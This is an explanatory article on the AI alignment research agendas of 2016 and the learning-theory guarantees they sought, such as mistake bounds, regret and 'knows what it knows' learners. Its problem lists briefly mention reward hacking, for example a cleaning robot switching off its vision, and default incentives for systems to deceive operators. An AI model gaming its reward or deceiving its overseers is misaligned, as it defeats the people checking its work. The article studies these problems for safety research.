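# Provable bounds and experiments in the AI alignment agendas of 2016

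## The 2016 agendas and the terms of learning theory

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of the early writing on it concerned hypothetical machines far more capable than people, and had little to do with the methods AI researchers were using. In 2015 and 2016, three bodies of work restated the problem in terms of machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. These were a series of blog posts by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had until then worked mostly on abstract theories of reasoning. Some of the problems they posed called for theorems, and others for experiments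 on existing systems.

### Three statements of the problem

*Paul Christiano's AI control blog* came first and ran to some forty posts, supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The six posts that MIRI later cited date from September 2015 to April 2016, and *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) followed on 28 May. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano argued for seeking "scalable" methods, which keep working at least as well as AI improves, and for testing them on contemporary systems. Many of the posts concern the act-based agent, his name in *Act based agents* for a system that serves its user's short-term preferences about each action rather than a long-term goal. The series also contains pure theory. *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, from January 2016, poses an open mathematical question about a system that imitates a person. Christiano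 wanted a worst-case limit on the system's number of "bad days".

On 21 June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, John Schulman of OpenAI and Christiano, then at Berkeley, posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from poor design of a machine learning system. Announcing the paper the next day, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and gave the aim as grounding the concerns in real machine learning research. The paper has five problems, which the authors illustrate with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

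- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for finding no mess should not switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should treat a stray phone differently from a candy wrapper, even though people can answer its questions only now and then.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
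- Robustness to distributional shift: it should notice when habits from one workplace are dangerous in another.

MIRI's agenda had a predecessor. In December 2014 the institute released, with the post *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein on aligning superintelligent systems. MIRI later changed its title, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, devote most of their attention to what a reliable reasoner would be in principle, whatever techniques its builders used. The 2016 agenda narrowed the premise. In *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*, MIRI (2016) announced on 4 May that half its research team would turn to the question of what happens if methods similar in character to present-day machine learning lead to general AI. The agenda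 itself, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, came out on 27 July. It has eight problems:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: get a system to notice and report cases whose correct label the training data leave open.
2. Robust human imitation: train a system to imitate people at complex and difficult tasks.
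3. Informed oversight: train a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its actions.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: aim a system at states of the world, not at readings on its sensors.
5. Conservative concepts: have a classifier learn concepts that leave out atypical examples and edge cases.
6. Impact measures: find a penalty that makes a system pursue its goal with few side effects.
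7. Mild optimization: have a system stop when the result is good enough.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: remove the default incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the agenda, problems 1 to 3 concern act-based agents, which gain safety by giving up some autonomy. The other five concern systems that pursue goals on their own in settings where human oversight is not feasible.

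The three efforts were connected. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, whose authors credited his blog and one other set of informal writings with inspiring parts of the paper. Taylor and colleagues thanked him for seeding many of their initial ideas and said he had strongly influenced the problems of informed oversight and human imitation in particular. As a result, the lists of problems overlap. MIRI's comparison matches inductive ambiguity identification with robustness to distributional shift, informed oversight with scalable oversight, and impact measures with negative side effects.

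The two papers differ on what would count as progress. Amodei and colleagues described their focus as "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems", and they proposed experiments for their problems. Taylor and colleagues said they would focus on guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They granted that this may seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning. How extreme it is depends on which guarantees learning theory can provide, and a small example is enough to show this.

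### A guarantee from a fixed distribution

Suppose the builder of a spam filter must choose one of 100 fixed rules, such as flagging every message with more than three links or every message from an unknown sender. Learning theorists call this set of candidates the hypothesis class. The builder has 1,000 correctly labeled messages, picks a rule that fits all of them, and wants to know how often it will err on new mail.

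The standard answer assumes that messages are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every message, old or new, comes independently from one fixed distribution. A rule that errs on more than 1% of that distribution gets a single message right with probability below 0.99, and 1,000 in a row with probability below $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.000043. At most 100 rules can be this bad, so the chance that even one of them fits the whole sample is below 0.0043. The builder can therefore be more than 99.5% confident that the chosen rule errs on at most 1% of mail. This result is a learning bound, a theorem that limits the errors, queries or loss a learner can incur under stated assumptions.

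The guarantee depends on new mail resembling old mail. Suppose that two of the rules agree on every message in English and disagree on every message in Portuguese, and that the sample of 1,000 messages contains no Portuguese. If one rule fits the sample, so does the other, and the builder may pick the wrong one. If the company then opens an office in Lisbon, the filter will misjudge every Portuguese message that arrives there. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to that mail.

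Taylor and colleagues considered a harder case, in which the data respond to the system. Spammers rewrite their messages once they learn what a filter blocks, so the filter's success changes the distribution, and "the guarantees disappear". Amodei and colleagues described the same dependence as an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in most machine learning systems, under which good performance is promised only when the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is difficult to check and rarely holds. Even when it does hold, an error rate of 1% still allows about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 messages.

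### Learning in rounds, and the halving bound

Online learning does not assume that the data come from a distribution. In each round, a message arrives, the learner predicts its label, and then it sees the correct label. There is no separate training period. This suited Christiano, who argued in *Handling adversarial errors* that however thorough the training is, the data will lack some features of the domain, so nobody can realistically declare the learning over. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, he proposed online guarantees as a precise model of what it means for an AI to "predict well".

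The messages can be chosen in any way, even by an opponent who picks each one to make the learner err. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) presents the model, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the late 1980s, as a two-player game. An adversary picks the correct rule from the class and then chooses the items. A learner has mistake bound $M$ if it errs at most $M$ times, whatever rule and items the adversary chooses.

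The adversary must label every message according to one of the 100 rules. This assumption, that the learner's class contains a correct hypothesis, is called realizability. Without it, the adversary could declare every prediction wrong, and no learner would have a finite mistake bound.

Even with realizability a careless learner can do badly. Suppose it follows some rule that has not yet erred and moves to another when that one fails. Each mistake may eliminate only a single rule, and the learner can err 99 times. The halving algorithm, which Littlestone used to prove mistake bounds in 1988, does much better:

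1. Keep a list of the rules that have fitted every label so far. At the start this is all 100.
2. When a message arrives, let the surviving rules vote, and predict with the majority.
3. When the correct label arrives, strike out every rule that voted against it.

The proof takes a few lines. When the learner errs, at least half of the surviving rules voted for the wrong label, and all of those go. (In a tie it is exactly half.) So after one mistake at most 50 rules survive, after two at most 25, and then at most 12, 6, 3 and 1. The correct rule never votes wrongly and never leaves the list. After six mistakes it is therefore the only rule left, and a seventh mistake is impossible. For a class $H$ of any finite size, at most $|H|/2^M$ rules survive $M$ mistakes, and at least one does, so

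$$1 \le \frac{|H|}{2^M}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad M \le \log_2 |H|.$$

For 100 rules the logarithm is 6.64, and since mistakes come in whole numbers, the bound is 6. It doesn't depend on the number of messages, so the filter makes at most six mistakes whether it processes ten thousand messages or ten billion, even if they come from a hostile sender. The bound also grows slowly with the number of rules, reaching only 19 for a million rules.

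Whether a cleverer learner could do better depends on the class. The exact limit is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) states this result and gives $\log_2 |H|$ as the upper limit on the dimension. Suppose that the 100 rules are all thresholds, so that rule $k$ flags a message with at least $k$ links. The adversary can repeatedly send a message that splits the remaining thresholds as evenly as possible and call the prediction wrong. This forces six mistakes, so halving is optimal. If each rule instead flags exactly one message, a different one for each rule, and passes everything else, halving makes at most one mistake, because the first error either reveals the flagged message or leaves only one possible rule.

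Halving can require too much computation to be practical. A straightforward version must poll every surviving rule in every round, as *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) points out for a class whose size can grow exponentially. This is trivial with 100 rules. For a neural network with a million on-off parameters, the theorem would guarantee at most a million mistakes, but the vote would include up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, more than any computer could hold.

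### When no rule is correct

Realizability is a strong assumption. Amodei and colleagues observed that nature is often more complicated than a family of models can capture, and that this remains a problem even for the family of all computer programs, because a finite amount of data only allows learning among programs up to some length. Without realizability, the halving algorithm eliminates even the best of the 100 rules after a single mistake, and it may eventually have no rules left.

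The usual way to relax realizability is to prove a bound on regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in the class. Krishnamurthy (2017) introduces regret for this purpose in *Online Learning and Convex Optimization*. If the best rule makes 40 mistakes over a year and the filter makes 90, the filter's regret is 50.

An algorithm with low regret has to demote rules without expelling them. In the weighted majority algorithm every rule starts with weight 1 and loses half its weight each time it errs, and the learner predicts with the heavier side. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side and shrinks by half, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. If the best of $n$ rules has erred $m$ times, its own weight is still $2^{-m}$, and the total cannot be less than this. Hence

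$$2^{-m} \le n \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M, \quad \text{so} \quad M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

With 100 rules, the best of which makes 40 errors, the filter makes at most 112 errors. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) combines the two methods in a learner that runs halving until it has eliminated every rule, then switches to weighted majority, carrying over each rule's error count.

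A randomized version of weighted majority has a smaller expected regret, at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln n}$ over $T$ rounds. For 100 rules, this limit is about 152 more mistakes than the best rule makes in 10,000 messages, and about 1,517 more in a million. The regret per message shrinks toward zero, so theorists count this as successful learning, but the limit on total regret keeps rising.

The grain of truth assumption lies between realizability and plain regret, and it matters for learners that output probabilities. Suppose the spam filter assigns each message a probability of being spam, and its loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 3 bits if it was one eighth. The learner's prior, meaning its probabilities before it sees any data, has a grain of truth if the true distribution makes up at least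 a fixed share $w$ of it. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a mixture between a good distribution and some others. The learner then gives any sequence of labels at least $w$ times the probability that the true distribution gives it. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of the true distribution by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however long it runs. With 100 candidates in equal shares, this bound is 6.64 bits, the same logarithm as in the halving bound.

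The assumption is usefully weaker than realizability because the learner can use a single opaque predictor instead of a list of separate hypotheses that includes the correct one. It must only be possible in principle to split the predictor's probabilities into parts, one of which is the truth.

### What a count of mistakes leaves open

The halving bound resembles the guarantee that Taylor and colleagues wanted but is weaker, because it limits how many mistakes the learner makes and not when it makes them. The learner makes at most six mistakes and the filter is perfect after the last one, but the last one can come arbitrarily late. In the class where each rule flags a single message, the filter can run for a million rounds without an error before the one message that matters arrives, and then get it wrong. A long clean record is no evidence that the mistakes are over, because rounds in which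 all the surviving rules agree do not eliminate any of them. "After a certain period" requires a period that someone can name in advance, and an adversary who controls the order of the messages can always hold that message back until the period has passed.

The theorem also leaves out how much harm each mistake does. It treats a lost newsletter and a forged payment order that gets through as one error each. Assigning a loss to each mistake is easy but does not help much. If a single mistake can cause a loss of up to $L$, the bound on total loss becomes $6L$. When $L$ is the loss from a catastrophe, an outcome that must not occur even once, a limit of six gives no protection. Regret bounds have the same weakness because they add up losses over time, so the average can be good even if one disaster occurs.

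It is also not obvious how a learner that must always answer could avoid this. If two rules fit the data so far but disagree about a message, any prediction is a guess. Taylor and colleagues pointed to a precedent for their stronger guarantee in the 2008 KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework of Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh, which lets the learner answer "don't know" instead.

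## MIRI's inductive ambiguity identification and learners that say "don't know"

Being able to answer "don't know" only helps a learner that does so in the right cases. Taylor and colleagues put the problem of identifying those cases first on their list, calling it inductive ambiguity identification. They wanted a system to detect when the training data leave a label open and to ask a person about it only when necessary. They were motivated by a concern with human values, which they described as complex and dependent on context. A system would have to learn these values from examples, and somebody would need to know which cases the examples don't cover.

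### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem with a "classic parable" from a 1992 work by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so well, after so little training, that the researchers become suspicious. They find that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. In a footnote, Taylor and colleagues added a story that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told about his own laboratory. People there had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to identify the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

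The reasoning holds whether or not the army ever built such a network. A rule based on brightness and a rule based on tank type fit the training pictures equally well. They disagree about American tanks in sunshine and Soviet tanks under cloud, and the training set contains neither. More pictures of the same kind would not show which rule is right. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data had no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request guidance. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, Taylor gave a simpler example. A classifier trained only on house cats and dogs may have no way to work out that a wild cat is a cat.

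A system that can query its user may still choose the wrong queries. Suppose the network has learned to classify pictures by brightness, and its builders now let it query the user about the pictures that are hardest for it to classify. Those will be pictures of medium brightness, perhaps gray rectangles with no vehicle in them. The user answers "not a Soviet tank" each time, and the network learns to label only very bright pictures as Soviet tanks. It now has a more precise boundary for the wrong concept. A useful query would have shown a picture for which brightness and tank type give different answers.

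### Bayesian, active and conformal methods

Several existing methods seem suited to this, and Taylor and colleagues found a fault in each.

A Bayesian classifier spreads probability over many possible settings of its parameters. Suppose one parameter, $L$, stands for how much the light level matters. The tank photographs leave $L$ uncertain, so the classifier is unsure about any picture whose label depends on $L$. It is hard to ensure that $L$ is among the parameters, and to track the probabilities efficiently when there are many parameters. Ordinary neural networks do not track this uncertainty and are notoriously overconfident. Taylor and colleagues saw progress in a 2016 result by Gal and Ghahramani, who showed that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, approximates a type of Bayesian model.

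Active learning comes closer. An active learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and requests labels that will eliminate some of them. In the tank case, it might request a label for a photograph of an American tank in sunshine, and that one label would rule out brightness as the explanation. The objection was that most of the theorems assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or i.i.d. test examples from a distribution that the learner could already access in training. The second assumption would fail if the Soviets heard about the classifier and began disguising their tanks. In practice, learners that choose their own questions may also ask people "weird" ones that yield little information, much like the gray rectangles, according to *Reliable prediction*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment.

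Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees that the set contains the correct one in, say, 95% of cases. An ambiguous picture should then receive both labels. But the guarantee assumes exchangeability (roughly, that every ordering of the examples is equally likely), which is only slightly weaker than i.i.d. It is also too weak when one error can do great harm. If Soviet tanks under cloud made up 3% of all pictures, a predictor could give every one of them only the label "American" and still meet its 95% target.

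### The "knows what it knows" game

The method that Taylor and colleagues thought most promising came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and observing the results. An agent of this kind affects which data it sees, so a theorem about i.i.d. examples is of little use to it. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a form of learning without that assumption. It takes the form of a game between a learner and its environment:

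1. The environment picks the correct hypothesis $h^*$ from the class $H$. The learner knows $H$ but not the choice.
2. In each round the environment picks an input and shows it to the learner. Both of its choices may be the worst possible for the learner.
3. The learner either gives an answer or outputs "don't know", for which the usual symbol is $\bot$.
4. An answer must be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one. A single answer outside this margin loses the whole game.
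5. After a "don't know", and only then, the learner sees the correct answer or a noisy observation of it.

The learner may lose with probability at most $\delta$. It must also keep the number of times it says "don't know" below a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, however long the game lasts, since otherwise it could win by never answering. Ideally the bound is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe the class.

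The margin $\varepsilon$ matters when answers are numbers. In Taylor's version of the game, the correct answer for a picture is the probability that a person would call it a cat, and the observation is one person's yes or no. For yes-or-no rules without noise, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are unnecessary, and the learner has to be right every time it answers.

### One hundred rules, ninety-nine questions

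The spam filter from the halving bound shows how to win the game. It has 100 fixed rules, one of which is correct, and messages arrive in any order. The procedure, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm, differs from halving in a single step:

1. Keep a list of the rules that have fitted every label so far.
2. When a message arrives, check what each surviving rule predicts. If they all agree, give that answer. If even one dissents, output "don't know".
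3. After a "don't know", look at the correct label and strike out every rule that predicted the other one.

The filter never gives a wrong answer, because the correct rule always predicts the correct label and so the filter never removes it. When all the surviving rules agree, their shared answer is therefore correct.

It also outputs "don't know" at most 99 times. Each "don't know" means that two surviving rules disagreed about a message, so at least one of them was wrong, and the filter removes it when it sees the label. The list starts with 100 rules and never falls below one, which gives the limit of 99. For any finite class $H$, the bound is $|H| - 1$.

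No procedure can improve on this for every class. In the earlier class, where each rule flags a single message of its own, suppose that rule 100 is correct and that messages 1 to 99 arrive in order. Rule 1 flags message 1 and the other 99 rules pass it, so a filter that must never be wrong has to ask. It learns that message 1 is harmless, which eliminates only rule 1. The same thing happens with each later message, so the filter asks 99 times.

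Halving makes at most one mistake on these rules. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, uses a larger version of the example, with one rule for every string of $n$ bits, to show how much the two kinds of bound can differ. A learner that is allowed mistakes still makes at most one, but a learner that is allowed none can need $2^n - 1$ "don't know"s, or 1,048,575 for strings of 20 bits. Li and colleagues gave another example, in which the rule is a conjunction of $n$ yes-or-no conditions, all of which must hold. There $n + 1$ mistakes are enough, but the number of "don't know"s may have to grow as fast as $2^{n/2}$.

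The gap also appears with less odd classes, such as the threshold rules, which classify messages by their number of links. Halving makes at most six mistakes on these rules. If the messages arrive with one link, then two, then three, and all of them turn out to be harmless, the filter that must never err asks about each of the first 99. An active learner that could choose its own messages would start near 50 links and find the right threshold in at most seven questions, but the KWIK filter has to take the messages in the order they arrive.

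The conversion in the other direction, from a KWIK bound to a mistake bound, is trivial. Balsubramani (2015) explains in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that a learner that guesses whenever a KWIK learner would output "don't know" makes at most one mistake for each "don't know". A good KWIK bound therefore always gives a good mistake bound, but the reverse is false, as the example of the single flagged messages shows.

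A KWIK learner asks more questions, but it says "don't know" where another learner would make a mistake. The KWIK bound does not limit how late the last "don't know" can come, just as a mistake bound does not limit how late the last mistake can come. The filter may run for ten years before it receives the message that divides its last two rules. It then outputs "don't know", and a person can look at the message before anything happens, provided someone is still there to answer. In this sense, KWIK meets the demand of Taylor and colleagues for zero significant mistakes.

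### Buying fewer questions with a few mistakes

In 2010 Sayedi and colleagues worked out how many fewer times a learner must say "don't know" if it may make a few mistakes. Suppose the filter may make one mistake, and sees the correct label after every round. It follows the majority of the surviving rules when fewer than 10 disagree, and otherwise says "don't know". Each "don't know" eliminates at least 10 rules, so there can be at most 10 of them before the first mistake. If the filter does make a mistake, only the rules that disagreed survive. There are fewer than 10 of these, so plain enumeration adds fewer than 10 further "don't know" answers. The total is at most 20, compared with 99 when no mistakes are allowed.

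With $k$ permitted mistakes, the general bound is

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

As the number of allowed mistakes $k$ grows, the learner needs fewer "don't know"s, until $k$ reaches the halving bound and it needs none. The arithmetic is the same as in an old puzzle where you have $k+1$ eggs to break and must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, and the KWIK filter had to treat the thresholds the same way.

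| Mistakes allowed | Most "don't know"s, 100 rules | Most "don't know"s, 1,000,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 13 | 300 |
| 3 | 12 | 126 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 |

The first permitted mistake reduces the number of "don't know" answers by far the most. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an algorithm that optimally trades mistakes against "don't know" answers for each particular hypothesis class, including infinite ones.

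Permitting a mistake is worse for MIRI's purpose than it looks, because the filter says "don't know" less often by overruling small minorities of rules. When each rule flags a single message, a filter with one permitted mistake passes every message up to and including the one it should stop. If that message is the forged payment order, the permitted mistake is a catastrophe.

### Linear rules and noisy labels

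The bound $|H| - 1$ gives no guarantee for infinite classes, but some of them have enough structure for a KWIK learner to succeed. Li and colleagues introduced KWIK learning with a small navigation problem. An agent must repeatedly cross a network by one of three paths. Each edge has three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights that the agent doesn't know. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle path and finds that an edge marked $[1,1,1]$ costs 3 and one marked $[1,0,0]$ costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations. An agent that adopts them will estimate a cost of 13 for the middle path and 14 for each of the others, so it will always take the middle path and never discover that the true weights are 1, 2 and 0, which give the top path a cost of 12.

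A KWIK learner determines which costs already follow from the data. The edge $[0,1,1]$ must cost 2, because $[0,1,1] = [1,1,1] - [1,0,0]$ and the costs subtract in the same way. The edge $[0,0,1]$, which lies on the top path, is not a linear combination of the edges observed so far, so the learner outputs "don't know". In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ edges can be linearly independent, so the learner outputs "don't know" at most $d$ times, even though the class contains infinitely many rules.

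The agent then provisionally assumes that the unknown edge is free, which encourages it to try the top path. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) notes that one can build an agent around a KWIK learner by driving its exploration toward the "don't know" areas. Li and colleagues designed the framework for a setting in which the agent responds to "don't know" by exploring. Taylor and colleagues needed the opposite response, in which the system stops and consults a person. The theorems apply to both, since they limit only how often the learner outputs "don't know".

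Noise makes everything more expensive. If the correct answer is a probability and the learner sees only yes or no, one observation settles nothing. To learn the bias of a single coin, Li and colleagues have the learner output "don't know" for the first

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

flips and then report the average. To be within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes 1,060 flips.

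Noise also makes it harder to choose between hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses each assign a probability to every input and one of them is correct. Without noise, one clear disagreement would identify the wrong one. With noise, the learner answers with the midpoint if the two probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Otherwise it outputs "don't know" and adds each hypothesis's squared error to that hypothesis's running total. It can drop the hypothesis with the larger total only after enough disagreements, about 3,300 by the formula of Li and colleagues with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. For $k$ hypotheses the number grows roughly as $(k/\varepsilon^2) \ln (k/\delta)$.

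For linear rules, noise raises the bound from $d$ to about $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is an increase from 10 questions to roughly ten million. Balsubramani reports a much better bound of about $d/\varepsilon^2$, or about 1,000 questions in the same example, for an adversary that must fix all the inputs in advance. The larger bound applies to an adversary that watches the learner and adapts, which is the kind that matters for spammers or disguised tanks.

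### Small classes and missing hypotheses

Taylor and colleagues admitted two limits. The first is that the known efficient algorithms cover only simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses and linear rules in few dimensions. For the neural network with a million on-off parameters, where the halving bound was a million mistakes, the enumeration bound is $2^{1{,}000{,}000} - 1$ questions, which is too many to be useful in practice. Using the structure of a problem can greatly reduce such numbers. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. To predict when a fight will break out, a learner that memorizes every possible group of 20 patrons may need 1,048,576 "don't know"s, while one that considers each pair of troublemaker and peacemaker needs at most 380. But somebody has to find the structure first, and Li and colleagues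 left open whether any measure of a class predicts its KWIK bound, as the Littlestone dimension predicts the number of mistakes.

The more serious limit is realizability, the assumption that the correct rule is on the list. The proof that the filter is never wrong depends on this assumption. As Taylor put it, "your hypotheses need to fit in your head", and a full description of the real world is too large to fit.

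When the correct rule is missing from its hypotheses, a KWIK learner can make mistakes without detecting them. Suppose a tank classifier's hypotheses all concern brightness and differ only in where they put the threshold. If an American tank is shown in bright sunshine, every hypothesis classifies it as Soviet, so the classifier confidently gives that answer. Since it receives correct labels only after saying "don't know", it never finds out that it was wrong. The enumeration algorithm can discover that the class is inadequate if the labels it does receive contradict every hypothesis, but the remaining hypotheses may all agree before that happens. Once only a single wrong rule remains, the classifier never says "don't know" again. Taylor and colleagues had objected that the hard part of using Bayesian classifiers is having the right variables, and KWIK learning has a version of the same problem.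 It detects ambiguity only between the hypotheses it has, so someone must first include hypotheses about the tanks themselves.

Li and colleagues listed the unrealizable case as an open problem. Three years later, in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied a version in which the best available hypothesis may be somewhat wrong and the learner's answers may be correspondingly less accurate. They proved that such a learner, if efficient, still yields an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but found that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues regarded this as a severe limitation because, even for linear rules, the number of labels the user must provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If that number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require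 about a billion labels, compared with 30 in the exact, noise-free case.

Realizability is easier to drop if the learner is allowed to make mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and a smaller one to declining to answer, and aims for low regret whether or not any hypothesis is correct. If the learner saw every label, KWIK would be the special case with an infinite penalty for wrong answers. With a finite penalty, the guarantee again limits only total regret, which can look acceptable even when one mistake is disastrous.

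### Taylor's restatement in terms of priors

Taylor tried to weaken realizability while keeping the concern with single disasters. Her formulation appears in the slides for the 2016 talk, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The learner has a prior $Q$ over mappings, where a mapping $f$ gives a yes-or-no label to every possible input. The world draws its mapping from some other prior $P$, which the learner does not know. The aim is for the learner to do almost as well, on average over $P$, as if it had known $P$ from the start. For arbitrary $P$ this is hopeless, so Taylor added a grain of truth assumption:

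$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}\, P(f) \quad \text{for every } f.$$

The learner may be wrong about how likely a mapping is, but it may underestimate that probability by at most a factor of $k$. If $k = 1$, the two priors are identical. A larger $k$ allows a worse prior.

The assumption has a useful consequence for rare disasters. Fix a plan for the learner, and add up the inequality over all the mappings on which that plan ends in catastrophe. The sum shows that

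$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le k \cdot Q(\text{catastrophe}).$$

If $k$ is 100 and the learner assigns the plan a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the true chance is at most one in 10,000. The learner can calculate the right side of this inequality from $Q$ and $k$, without knowing $P$. The earlier bound on logarithmic loss also holds, with $1/k$ in place of the share $w$.

It also gives a new account of ambiguity. Suppose the learner estimates a 1% chance that a message is a forged payment order. This estimate could combine a view with 99% of the weight, on which the message is certainly genuine, and a view with 1%, on which it is certainly forged. When $k$ is 100, the assumption allows either view to be true, so the learner ought to ask. If the estimate is instead one in a million, the chance of forgery is at most one in 10,000 on any view with at least 1% of the weight, and the learner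 can reasonably proceed.

The inequality applies only to the initial probabilities. After updating on data, the learner can underestimate a danger by more than a factor of $k$ if $Q$ predicted those data better than $P$ did. The guarantee may therefore fail if the learner repeats the same test for each message. The inequality also does not limit how often a cautious learner would have to ask, whereas KWIK learning provides such a limit for small classes.

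In the version that MIRI published, Taylor wrote that the line of research was incomplete, and that "initial results" suggested a learner could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic behavior in at least some settings, such as online supervised learning. She pointed readers to later work, including *Online Learning 1*, a post about one of her ideas for combining a weighted ensemble of predictors. The post measures success by cumulative regret.

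### Conservative concepts

A classifier that recognizes its own ambiguities would also help with learning conservative concepts, another item on MIRI's list. Taylor and colleagues imagined training a system on 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 counterexamples, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept that fits the data may well include extremely small screwdrivers, which are cheap to make but useless. The narrowest concept includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, so a system using it would have to report that it cannot make any more. The researchers wanted a conservative concept between these two, with which the system would make a fairly ordinary screwdriver.

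The obvious approach, training a classifier and having the system build whatever scores highest, tends to go wrong because the search leads toward strange objects that nobody thought to include among the counterexamples. MIRI's version of the talk cites an experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in which a classifier correctly labeled a picture a panda with 57% confidence, then labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a tiny change to the picture. Adding such cases to the training data helps only up to a point, since people may find them hard to label and the classifier will still get other cases wrong.

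One proposal by Taylor and colleagues was to define the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. For a KWIK learner with a list $V$ of surviving hypotheses, this is

$$C = \{x : h(x) = \text{yes for every } h \in V\}.$$

If the correct hypothesis is in $V$, everything in $C$ is a real screwdriver. $C$ contains all the positive training examples, and it can only grow as further labels eliminate hypotheses. Most importantly, this KWIK guarantee holds however the system comes up with its candidates. An accuracy of 99% on typical objects offers little protection once the system searches for the object to build, because the search may find one that the system misclassifies.

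The drawback is that $C$ leaves out some good screwdrivers. Taylor accepted this in her own example about sandwiches, where refusing some good ones is a less risky error than accepting a toxic one.

The result again depends on which hypotheses are in the class. If it contains only simple rules, they may all classify a microscopic screwdriver as a screwdriver, and $C$ will include it. If it contains a rule for every possible set of objects, one surviving hypothesis is that only the 10,000 training examples count as screwdrivers, and $C$ shrinks to exactly those. A comment on Arbital raises the related concern that a system that has learned what a good burrito is from fresh and stale ones might make the freshest burrito imaginable, or go even further in whatever direction separates fresh from stale. A mixture of hypotheses would prevent this if one of them were that a burrito can be too fresh,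 but the commenter did not find it obvious that the mixture would include it.

Even a conservative concept would cover only part of what people want. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* considers a system that must produce smiles. If the system had a conservative concept of a smile and were similarly restricted to familiar ways of causing one, it would not fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, but it might still give people heroin. The page therefore treats conservatism as one possible component of a safe system. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative" describes a single natural property of concepts or only a loose set of intuitions about what looks normal.

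## Christiano's problem of limiting the damage from bad hypotheses

A KWIK learner avoids errors by answering "don't know", but it needs a manageable class of hypotheses that includes a correct one. Christiano wanted to use whichever learning methods worked best in practice, and he expected them to make some mistakes. He asked how a larger system could survive a few mistakes at the worst possible moments. Part of the answer is a theorem that limits the total influence of a bad hypothesis, meaning one that matches the intended hypothesis on almost all data but departs from it on a few inputs, possibly in order to do harm. The theorem covers only questions for which the learner later sees the right answer. Choosing those questions is an open problem that Christiano posed in January 2016.

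### Designing for a few worst-case errors

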